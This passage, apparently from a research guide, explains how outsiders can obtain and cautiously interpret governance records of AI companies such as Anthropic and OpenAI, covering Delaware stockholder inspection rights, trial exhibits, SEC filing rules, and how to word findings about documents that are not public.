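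**Stockholder inspection.** Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law sets no minimum holding, so someone with one Class A share in Anthropic can ask for its records, although suing over the balance of interests requires owning $2 million of stock. The stockholder must describe a purpose related to owning the stock, so curiosity about AI safety would not be enough. The records must be specifically related to that purpose. A stockholder who suspects wrongdoing needs some credible evidence of it first.

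Amendments in March 2025 limited most requests to a list of formal records, including board and committee minutes, papers given to directors, and certain contracts with stockholders. The Voting Agreement might qualify, but the company can make confidentiality a condition of access, so a stockholder may learn what the records contain but be unable to publish it.

This route works less well at OpenAI. An investor in OpenAI Group PBC could ask for that company's minutes, but the SSC is a committee of the Foundation, which has no stockholders. The Foundation's directors can inspect its books for purposes related to their role. Paul Christiano could therefore read the written consent, although his duties to the Foundation would limit what he could disclose.

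**Court exhibits.** Elon Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's internal papers public. The Verge's *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026) lists those the court released from 29 April. In an email exchange from June 2015, six months before the nonprofit existed, Sam Altman proposed a lab to "create the first general AI" and wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". The nonprofit's original certificate mentions neither. The email is evidence of what a founder wanted, but it created no duty, and it became public only because a party to the case chose to use it.

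If OpenAI goes public, it will probably have to publish the SSC contract and the Support and Services Agreement, both listed in the first table, perhaps with redactions. SEC rules generally require a company to file its contracts with the major stockholders named in its registration statement, unless the contracts are immaterial, and the Foundation would be one of those stockholders. The 2024 written consent could stay private because it is a board resolution, not a contract.

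The SEC also publishes the letters in which its staff question a company about its registration statement and the company replies, but no sooner than 20 business days after the statement takes effect. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so its letters could appear on EDGAR from mid-December 2026. If the staff asked how the trust can be overruled, the company's answer may be clearer than the prospectus.

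### Reasoning from a missing document

A missing clause is proof that a duty doesn't exist only if the duty would have to be in a particular document and the reader has all of that document. Meta's certificate meets both conditions for a public benefit purpose, because a company can have such a purpose only if its certificate states it. The MOU nearly meets them for promises to California, because paragraph 25 provides that the document contains all the agreed terms and that no other understanding on the subject binds the parties. A secret side promise to California about profit caps, for example, would have no force if made before the parties signed. Paragraph 25 doesn't rule out later agreements, promises to Delaware, or duties in contracts between the Foundation and its business.

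When a public document cites a private one, the duty may exist, but outsiders can't check its terms. It would therefore be wrong to report either that the SSC has power over internal testing or that it doesn't.

No official record confirms that DeepMind's ethics agreement exists. A reader can report what journalists have described, as long as they attribute it to them. Google's silence isn't evidence either way, since a company has little reason to publish such a contract or to deny having one.

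Stein-Perlman's essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* is a good model of how to write about a gap in the public records. He put "maybe" in the title and updated the essay when new facts appeared. One update quotes a 2024 press interview in which a man speaking about Anthropic's structure said that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and would not count toward the supermajority needed to change the trust's rules. That weakened one of Stein-Perlman's main worries two years before the listing, but he could not confirm the remark without the Trust Agreement.

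| What the reader has | What follows | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document in which the duty would have to appear | There is no such duty | "Meta's certificate names no public benefit." |
| A public reference to an unpublished contract | The duty may exist; its terms are unknown | "The MOU provides for a contract on the SSC's approval right. No copy was known to be public in December 2026." |
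| A contract with redactions | The duty exists; its size is unknown | "Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic has withheld." |
| A refusal from a public office | The office claims an exemption | "The office withheld the record as part of an investigation." |
| Press reports only | The document may exist | "Journalists have described an ethics agreement from 2014. Neither company is known to have published it." |
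| A search that found nothing | Very little | "A search of EDGAR and the company's website on 5 December 2026 found no such agreement." |

Every finding that a document is not public needs a date. On 7 October 2026, loops correctly wrote that the Trust Agreement was not public, but Anthropic filed it 19 days later.
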